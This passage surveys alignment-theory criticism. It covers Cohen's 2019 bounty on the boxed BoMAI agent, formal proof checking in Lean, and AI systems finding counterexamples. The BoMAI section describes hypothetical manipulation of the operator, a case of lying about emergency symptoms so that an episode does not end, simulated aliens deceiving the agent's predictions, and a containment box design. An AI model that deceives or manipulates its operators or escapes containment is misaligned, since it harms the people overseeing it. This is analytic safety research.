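Christiano returned in 2026 to run ARC. He described its programme as two bets: that everything a trained network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He thought the first very likely and the second less likely than not. He gave ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. His even odds in 2021 are not directly comparable, because they concerned whether a solution existed at all. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But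 ARC's bets are specific enough that people could tell if they failed, and he thought that if they do fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

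## Inviting other researchers to find errors: the boxed agent bounty of 2019

In early 2019 Michael Cohen, who later disputed the malign prior argument, offered money for criticism of an existing proposal, whereas ARC's later contest paid people to build new ones. The proposal described an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Cohen's forum post, presented a proof that, under four assumptions, the agent would eventually be as intelligent as a human and "benign". Cohen believed the proof but wanted members of the Alignment Forum to look for mistakes before he put the paper on arXiv, a preprint server where other researchers could cite it.

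### An agent that gains nothing outside its room

AIXI has a reason to seize control of its rewards because it plans for its whole life. BoMAI plans only to the end of the current episode, which lasts a fixed number of steps. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and enters rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns 0. The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, and the rewards for that episode are fixed by the time the operator leaves, so taking over the world would earn it nothing.

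At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model of the world and plans with it. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, and this is more likely when the agent expects to learn a lot. Cohen did not let the agent explore by itself because an agent that explored enough might try killing everyone to test whether that brought a reward. The theorem about intelligence is that, for any given margin, the agent's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin only finitely many times, with probability 1.

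The safety theorem is harder to prove, because the agent also has to believe that the outside world is useless to it. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) explain the main obstacle in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, the version published at the AAAI conference. The agent could model the reward as the number the operator enters or as whatever number the computer's memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two models fit the data equally well. But an agent that believed the second might trick the operator into starting a process outside that would later change the memory.

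The 2019 draft dealt with this by penalizing slow models and adding an "amnesia antechamber", which could make a departing operator forget the episode. A model that simulated later events to predict the memory would then sometimes simulate a future that never happened. The draft's useless computation assumption was roughly that this wasted work would make such models slower than honest ones. Its natural prior assumption was meant to rule out strange models that happened to have short descriptions.

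### Eight prizes

Cohen opened a comment thread for each assumption and another for the box, and promised $365 in prizes, or $15 per comment if that came to less. If one person found an error and another repaired it, both could expect similar prizes. Eight comments by four people won a total of $365.

| Prize | Commenter | Objection | Change that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | Wei Dai | A short program that simulates aliens might predict the data accurately | None credited |
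| $90 | Paul Christiano | The prior ignores the time taken to construct a model | New prior in May 2019 |
| $40 | Wei Dai | The operator might leave with dangerous ideas | None listed |
| $35 | Paul Christiano | Simulated aliens can turn simple physics into a fast approximation | None credited |
| $20 | Wei Dai | "Benign" promises too much | New title in May 2019 |
| $20 | Paul Christiano | Answers will look good to a human without being good | None listed |
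| $20 | cousin_it | The agent's models might contain simulated suffering | None listed |
| $20 | David Krueger | Simulating the operator's thoughts about the future helps to simulate the future | None credited |

Dai objected to the word "benign" because BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind if that brought the highest reward. It could also give harmful advice to keep an episode from ending. For example, if the operator describes symptoms that need emergency treatment and asks whether they do, BoMAI will say no, because an operator who leaves for the hospital ends the episode. Cohen had used "benign" to mean only that the agent has no goals in the outside world, and asked for a better word. A commenter, apparently Dai, suggested "unambitious", and Cohen adopted it in the title.

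Changing the word did not resolve Dai's worry about side effects. An agent seeking high rewards might persuade the operator to adopt a worldview that makes them generous with rewards, and the operator might then spread that worldview to people outside. Cohen thought such a catastrophe was unlikely because BoMAI would not be aiming for one, but neither Cohen nor Dai had a way to estimate the risk.

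### A prior that was easy to cheat

Christiano's $90 comment concerned the penalty for slow models. In simplified form, the draft gave each model a weight of

$$2^{-K}\times\beta^{\,t}$$

where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the model's description, $t$ is the number of steps the model needs per episode, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula charges for the time that the printing program takes.

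Suppose an honest simulation of the room takes $10^{15}$ steps per episode and $\beta$ is 0.999. The speed penalty is then equivalent to adding about 1.4 trillion bits to the model's description. But another program could precompute the predictions for the first $N$ episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and print a model that looks them up in a table. This takes a few extra bits, plus the bits needed to specify $N$, and avoids nearly all of the penalty. A short program can specify an enormous $N$. Christiano calculated that the lookup table would be favored until $N$ exceeded roughly the largest number that a trillion-bit program can print, so the speed penalty would have no effect over any length of time that could matter.

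The objection did not disprove the theorem, because the theorem is about what happens eventually. Cohen remembered thinking about precomputed predictions but had not noticed how bad the problem was before the limit is reached. The version posted to arXiv in May 2019 used a prior based on the number of states in the Turing machine that simulates the world, a change Cohen credited to Christiano's comment. Cohen had argued against a similar choice in the discussion, saying it would favour models that are simply universal machines.

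### Aliens under a speed limit

Dai's comment, which earned $120, applied the malign prior argument to a prior that penalizes slow programs. Simulating quantum physics on an ordinary computer seems to take exponential time, so for a long while BoMAI's most probable model would be some fast approximation. Writing that approximation down directly might take many more bits than writing a program that simulates aliens who have a reason to invent it. The aliens could predict the operator accurately until they were ready to manipulate him or her.

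Cohen replied that a program containing aliens who run a prediction method must be slower than a program that only runs the method. Dai answered that the program with the aliens could still be shorter. If the penalty is weak enough for BoMAI to learn the true physics in a reasonable time, it is also too weak for that difference in speed to matter.

Christiano's $35 comment explained why the aliens' program might be so much shorter. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits to write down and a good fast approximation takes 100,000. The prior penalizes a program for all 100,000 bits if it specifies the approximation directly, while simulated scientists could discover the 1,000-bit laws and derive the approximation from them. Cohen countered that a program that does science and stays honest should be shorter than one that does the same science and later deceives. Their disagreement depended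 on whether anyone could specify the scientific method without specifying scientists who have goals, which they did not settle.

A stronger penalty only delays the problem, because the penalty is fixed while evidence accumulates with every episode. If a slow model starts 1,000 bits behind and predicts half a bit better per episode, it catches up after 2,000 episodes. With a penalty ten times as large, it catches up after 20,000. Dai noticed this after reading the mathematics more closely and doubted that any setting of $\beta$ would make a qualitative difference. Cohen answered that the penalty only had to decide between equally accurate models, not outweigh accuracy. It had to outweigh any advantage the dangerous model got from being shorter, and a single small enough $\beta$ would do this for all of them.

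### A device the theorem did not need

The most searching objection, from Christiano, won no prize. He argued that the theorem did not need the amnesia antechamber. Whenever a bad model leads the agent to do something that the intended model would not, the two models predict different results, and the bad one tends to lose probability. This can happen only finitely many times, so after some episode it never happens again, with or without the antechamber.

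Cohen first replied that the model based on the computer's memory would never lose probability if nobody tampered with the memory, because its predictions would always match. Christiano agreed but said that the model would then do no harm. If the agent ever acted on it, the predictions would diverge and the model would be tested.

Cohen then explained that the antechamber was there to avoid relying on such a test, which amounts to trial and error with unsafe actions. The draft was supposed to make the agent safe without requiring it to misbehave first. Christiano thought this aim was sensible but that the theorem did not express it. He was also not convinced that the antechamber achieved it, since other things similar to the memory could cause the same trouble. Cohen granted that failing to think of a dangerous model was weak evidence that none existed, since he had taken months to notice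 the one based on memory.

This exposed a gap between what the theorem states and what its author wanted it to establish. A referee who checked only whether each line followed from the previous one could have missed the gap.

### The version published in 2020

The paper that AAAI published drops the antechamber, the useless computation assumption and the natural prior assumption. Its prior penalizes memory instead of time. Each model has two work tapes. It can use an unlimited tape between episodes to update its representation of the outside world, but during an episode it can use only a tape with $\ell$ cells. The model's weight is proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$. A model that needs 20 more cells than an otherwise equal model gets about a millionth of that model's weight if $\beta$ is 0.5, and $10^{-20}$ of it if $\beta$ is 0.1.

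The proof in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* then has three steps:

1. The agent's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its actions almost perfectly.
2. If $\beta$ is small enough, that model eventually needs no more memory than the true one. Suppose all the models that need more memory start with a combined weight 1,000 times smaller than the true model's. To keep regaining the lead, they would have to keep fitting the data 1,000 times better than the truth, and the probability that this happens infinitely often is at most 1 in 1,000.
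3. Any accurate model in which the agent could gain by changing the outside world needs more memory than the true one, so step 2 rules it out.

The third step is the new space requirements assumption. It rests on the idea that simulating the room and the outside world during an episode takes more memory than simulating the room alone. Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence in OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard tasks for learning programs. Among the programs that scored above the median, those for larger environments used more memory. Cohen and colleagues called this a proof of concept, which is fair because the assumption covers every accurate but dangerous model, including bizarre ones that nobody would write, while the programs in the sample were all written to do well at a task.

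The paper still has no result about how long the agent takes to become safe. Christiano had pointed out in the discussion of the draft that its theorem allowed simulated aliens to cause trouble any finite number of times, and the 2020 theorem allows this too. Dai had also objected to a sentence in the draft which suggested that everything was conspiring to make the agent benign throughout its life. Cohen agreed that this would be misleading if aliens could control the agent early on, but did not think they could. The published paper has nearly the same sentence, which now reads "everything is conspiring to make the agent unambitious".

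### Which changes came from the comments

Cohen directly credited a comment only for the prior of May 2019. The change of title followed an exchange in which a commenter had proposed the new word. The physical design of the box also has a clear origin. One reader asked how the box would keep information in, and Cohen described an operator in a glass box, surrounded by a vacuum, a concrete box, another vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage. The operator would type by blocking laser beams, and a rise in pressure in either vacuum would set off explosives. Cohen said that the draft had left these details out, and the 2020 paper has an appendix with a design for the box. (Another reader said that no such box could be trusted against a superintelligence that might understand physics better than its builders.)

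The larger changes of 2020 are harder to trace. They removed the antechamber, which Christiano had called unnecessary, and two assumptions, one that Krueger had questioned and one that Dai's aliens had put in doubt. But in his note on the new version, Cohen says only that its prior is much better and doesn't name a commenter. The paper thanks Dai, Christiano and Tom Everitt for their feedback. Their criticism probably contributed, though Cohen might have found a better prior anyway. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), kept the idea of limiting memory.

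### How much checking the bounty bought

The eight prizes went to criticisms of the assumptions, the name, and the agent's behaviour before the limit. None was for an invalid step in the proof. Dai wrote the comment about "benign" before reading most of the mathematics. The bounty is therefore good evidence that the draft had serious weaknesses, but not that anyone had checked the proof line by line.

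The bounty also depended on very few people. Dai and Christiano won $325 of the $365 awarded. Of the total, $245 went to three comments about the prior, a subject Christiano had been writing about since 2016. With different readers, Cohen might have received a different or much shorter list of flaws.

Ordinary publication can be worse than a bounty at exposing errors. Harms's formula for human power, the first proof for prover-estimator debate and the proofs that Solomonoff's predictor converges on every random sequence all appeared with flaws that nobody had caught. These cases do not show how common such errors are, because unnoticed ones are not counted, but they are a reason not to treat readers' silence as approval.

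Money alone does not keep people interested. The AI Alignment Prize, a contest for new alignment work, ran from 2017 to 2019. According to LessWrong's page on the prize, its four rounds drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries, although the last round paid the most, at $20,000. The page mentions the prize's lack of prestige and the time it took from the organizers as bottlenecks. The ELK contest later drew far more entries with much larger prizes. Cohen's bounty cost only about $46 per winning comment, but Cohen also had to spend a great deal of time answering objections, some through a dozen or more replies.

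## Proof checkers and AI systems as critics

None of the prizes in Cohen's bounty went to an error in a step of the proof, which is the kind of error a computer can find. A proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. The best-known proof checker in this field is Lean. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, does all the checking. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not the proof, however long it is.

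People who rely on a machine-checked proof also have to trust the formal statement of the theorem. Somebody translates the theorem from ordinary mathematics into Lean, and in general no program can tell whether the translation means what its author intended. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) treats this as the part of the work that people still have to do themselves.

A translation into Lean can easily go wrong. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart, and conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$. Stating this in Lean requires a definition of distance. If the plane is entered as pairs of real numbers, Lean's library uses the larger of the horizontal and vertical gaps as the distance, so (0,0) and (1,1) are 1 apart instead of about 1.41. With 500 points on the left side of a unit square and 500 on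 the right, each left-hand point is then 1 away from each right-hand point, which makes 250,000 pairs, or $n^2/4$ in general. Lean would accept this as a disproof, although Erdős was asking about ordinary Euclidean distance. *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false* avoids this error in Lean by specifying Euclidean distance.

### Alignment theorems in Lean

Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, put a theorem about doubly-efficient debate into Lean. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called it a fairly simple theorem and a baby step. It states that the protocol reaches the right answer with a probability of at least 3/5, whichever side is honest. When the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the two figures of 3/5 were marks out of 5, Irving answered that they were probabilities, that they only had to exceed 1/2, and that this version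 of the statement was pretty lazy. (If each run is right 60 percent of the time, a majority vote over 101 runs is right about 98 percent of the time.)

The project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, reports no error in the original paper but lists some differences between the paper and the Lean version. The published theorem assumes that small changes in the oracle's answers have only a small effect on the result of the computation. The Lean version requires this in fewer cases, so its theorem is slightly stronger. It also leaves out memory use and measures time only by the number of oracle queries. The Lean proof therefore confirms that the protocol gives correct answers, but not everything the paper claims about its time and memory use.

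In *Outcome indistinguishability* (2025), Irving announced a Lean proof of a result he needed for later work on AI safety. The result is that, for any fixed collection of tests, there is a small circuit whose predictions the tests can barely distinguish from the truth. This was apparently an ingredient of prover-estimator debate, but checking one ingredient does not rule out errors elsewhere in a proof, and the main theorem of prover-estimator debate first appeared with an error.

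Other projects depend more heavily on their definitions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing expected utility (the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem). The paper presents this result as a foundation for alignment, with provable upper limits on catastrophic outcomes. But those limits apply to whatever the code defines as catastrophic, and Lean can't check whether that definition covers the catastrophes people worry about.

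Lean would also have accepted a proof that Harms's formula gives Alice more power when her servants make fewer mistakes, but that proof would have revealed nothing about the policy that ruins everything. An attempt to prove that the highest-scoring policy is obedient would have failed, and might have led Harms to the flaw sooner. So formalization is most useful as criticism when the author tries to prove the general claim the proposal depends on.

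Few alignment researchers have used proof checkers. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) recommends that self-contained results about toy models increasingly come with a Lean proof. It supplies Lean proofs for two of its own theorems, chosen partly because Lean's existing library already had the mathematics they needed. In a forum post, the user lunatic at large complained that the library contained almost no game theory, which anyone formalizing the off-switch game would need.

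### Counterexamples found by AI

A proof checker can only check a proof it is given, whereas an AI system can look for counterexamples itself. AI systems were poor at this in early 2025. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from programming contests and asked models to find an input on which each one failed.

One of their illustrations is a program that packs a bag by always taking the item with the highest value per kilogram. Suppose the bag holds 9 kg, and the items are one of 7 kg worth \$8 and three of 3 kg worth \$3 each. The program takes the 7 kg item and has no room for anything else, so the bag holds \$8 worth of items instead of the \$9 it would have held with the three smaller ones.

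The best systems refuted fewer than 9 percent of the programs, although one of them, OpenAI's o3-mini, could solve about 48 percent of the same problems from scratch. Sinha and colleagues concluded that finding a subtle mistake can be harder for a model than solving the problem.

This result is now only of historical interest, because in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances. Erdős had found many pairs of points at distance 1 in a square grid, which corresponds to the numbers $a+bi$ with whole $a$ and $b$. The model used more complicated number systems, whose symmetries produce many more such pairs. According to OpenAI (2026), the proof gives arrangements of $n$ points, for infinitely many values of $n$, with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs at distance 1. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014.

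OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture concerns an infinite family of arrangements, so nobody could check it by counting pairs in a picture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians, gives a shorter proof that needs algebraic number theory. Two Lean proofs came later. *Erdos90*, by plby, contains a proof of OpenAI's result. *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* proves a weaker version, which AI systems directed from a single session formalized in one working day. Its description states exactly how it differs from OpenAI's theorem and reports a check with a tool called comparator, which takes a separate file containing only the intended statement and confirms that the proof establishes that statement from the standard axioms.

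The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 was much easier to check. The conjecture concerned maps made of polynomials. If a number called the Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, the map can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture was that it can then be reversed as a whole. Work with the AI model Claude Fable led to this map:

$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\ y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\ 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

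Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends $(0,0,-\tfrac14)$, $(1,-\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1,\tfrac32,\tfrac{13}{2})$ to the same point, $(-\tfrac14,0,0)$, so nobody can recover the input from the output. Anyone can check this by hand. For the second input, the last coordinate of the output is $2+4.5-6.5=0$.

Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with another proof checker, Isabelle, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated the day of the announcement. The conjecture is still open for two variables. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao explained why brute force was unlikely to find such a map. A typical map of this degree has only 360 coefficients to adjust, but more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would have to vanish.

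These problems suit AI systems because the claims are precise, so a model can pursue many unlikely ideas and discard the ones that fail. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians, told *Scientific American* that AI systems can work on difficult problems for longer than people without being overwhelmed. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term witness-admitting for fields in which a wrong answer has a short piece of evidence against it, such as a counterexample or a bad step, that a person can check without understanding the whole answer. If nobody finds such evidence, the answer has survived scrutiny but may still be wrong.

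### A broken proof about natural latents

Some alignment theory is precise enough for the same treatment. John Wentworth and David Lorell study natural latents, variables that capture what several observations have in common. The temperature of a room is roughly such a variable for two thermometers in it. Once we know the temperature, one reading tells us little more about the other, and either reading alone is enough to estimate the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell hope that these variables stay the same when different minds describe the world differently, which would help people understand an AI's concepts.

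A latent $\Lambda$ for observations $X$ and $Y$ has two errors. The mediation error is the information that $X$ and $Y$ still share once $\Lambda$ is known. The redundancy error measures how much $\Lambda$ depends on anything that one observation alone does not reveal. Some latents include random noise, but a deterministic latent must be almost completely recoverable from either observation. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that if a noisy latent has a small total error, some deterministic latent has a total error at most $C$ times as large, for a fixed $C$.

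In August 2025 they posted a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, with $C=9$. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to improve that constant. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that they found a fatal flaw in the proof after about 20 hours, and that Lorell helped them strengthen their counterexamples until the error in one step was unbounded. A follow-up post about a new paper, *Natural Latents*, had already relied on the proof and needed a correction.

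A year later Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write a proof in Lean, and announced the result, with a new constant of 1,771, in *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. Lorell considered the argument too ugly to write out in prose, but there was good reason to believe it, because another researcher had already written a Lean statement of the conjecture by hand and the proof, slightly adapted, passed comparator's check against that statement. A reader had also spent weeks on the problem with the model Fable, and the work appeared to reach a similar result. But Fable kept finding and fixing flaws and never completed a Lean proof, which left the reader unsure how much of the result was real.

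Participants in the discussion soon brought the constant below 7. Numerical searches, mostly on variables with two or three values, had suggested that it could go as low as about 1.8, but someone then used a computer to prove that a larger example requires a constant above 2.

The same discussion contains a real case of a correct theorem about the wrong quantity. One participant announced a Lean proof for any number of observations, and was happy with the formal definitions after looking them over. While answering a question, the participant noticed that the proof covered latents recoverable from all but one of the observations, whereas the intended theorem was about latents recoverable from any single observation. These conditions are the same for two observations and differ only for three or more. Lean accepted the proof because it was valid for the definitions as written. The participant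 later added the intended version.

An AI system also refuted a claim. A commenter wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the noisy one and its redundancy error is at most a fixed multiple of the noisy one's. Another reader posted a counterexample from Claude Opus 5. Let $X$ be a fair coin toss, and let $Y$ be a copy of it that is wrong with probability $q$. The noisy latent reveals $X$ with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise reveals nothing. With $q=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the errors in bits are:

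| Latent | Mediation | Redundancy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy: reveals $X$ 1 percent of the time | 0.5257 | 0.0047 | 0.5304 |
| Deterministic: always the same value | 0.5310 | 0 | 0.5310 |
| Deterministic: copy of $X$ | 0 | 0.4690 | 0.4690 |

The constant latent's mediation error is slightly over the limit. The copy of $X$ meets the limit, and no other deterministic latent that meets it has a smaller redundancy error, but the copy's redundancy error is 100 times the noisy latent's. If the noisy latent reveals $X$ only 0.1 percent of the time, the ratio is 1,000, so no fixed multiple is enough. Lorell's theorem is unaffected because it compares totals.

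The commenter agreed that the stronger version was false and turned to a weaker one. This meets the test for an exposed flaw, but the flaw was small because the claim was a variant of a lemma, not a plan for making AI safe. Two people found the more important flaw in the 2025 proof. If an AI system broke a whole proposal, as Cederborg did with the random-dictator rule, that would be much stronger evidence of its value as a critic.

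### Criticism that no program can check

In a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates work that people can evaluate by experiments or formal methods from what he calls conceptual research, in which people think, argue and reach a view but never get to see the answer. This category includes criticizing alignment approaches that nobody can test yet. He thinks people's record in such fields looks weak because experts go on disagreeing for so long. An AI critic may also tell its users what they want to hear, and they would have trouble noticing.

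Many criticisms of idealized proposals have one part that a proof checker can check and another that it can't. Lean could check that AIXI with a dogmatic prior never presses the other button, but not whether that prior is too contrived to matter. It could check the arithmetic of Maria's choice between the monastery and the family, but it can't help answer Rosati's question of why Maria should care what a better-informed version of herself would want.

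Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers were limited to problems where a score can settle whether a method works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents invent ways to train ten faults, such as deception and flattery, out of small models. A separate program scored each method, and a further benchmark was hidden from the agents. For all ten faults, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. It also beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which experienced researchers had offered one, though the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

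Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks exist for them, and contrasted them with harder problems such as eliciting latent knowledge, where human judges might miss an automated researcher's errors. Nobody can test CEV against a hidden benchmark. Carlsmith hopes that automated researchers will first do much experimental work, including tests of debate and other methods of judging arguments, and that people can then use the best of these methods on conceptual questions. He acknowledges that such tests are harder to run in philosophy and similar fields, where people agree less about which answers are right.
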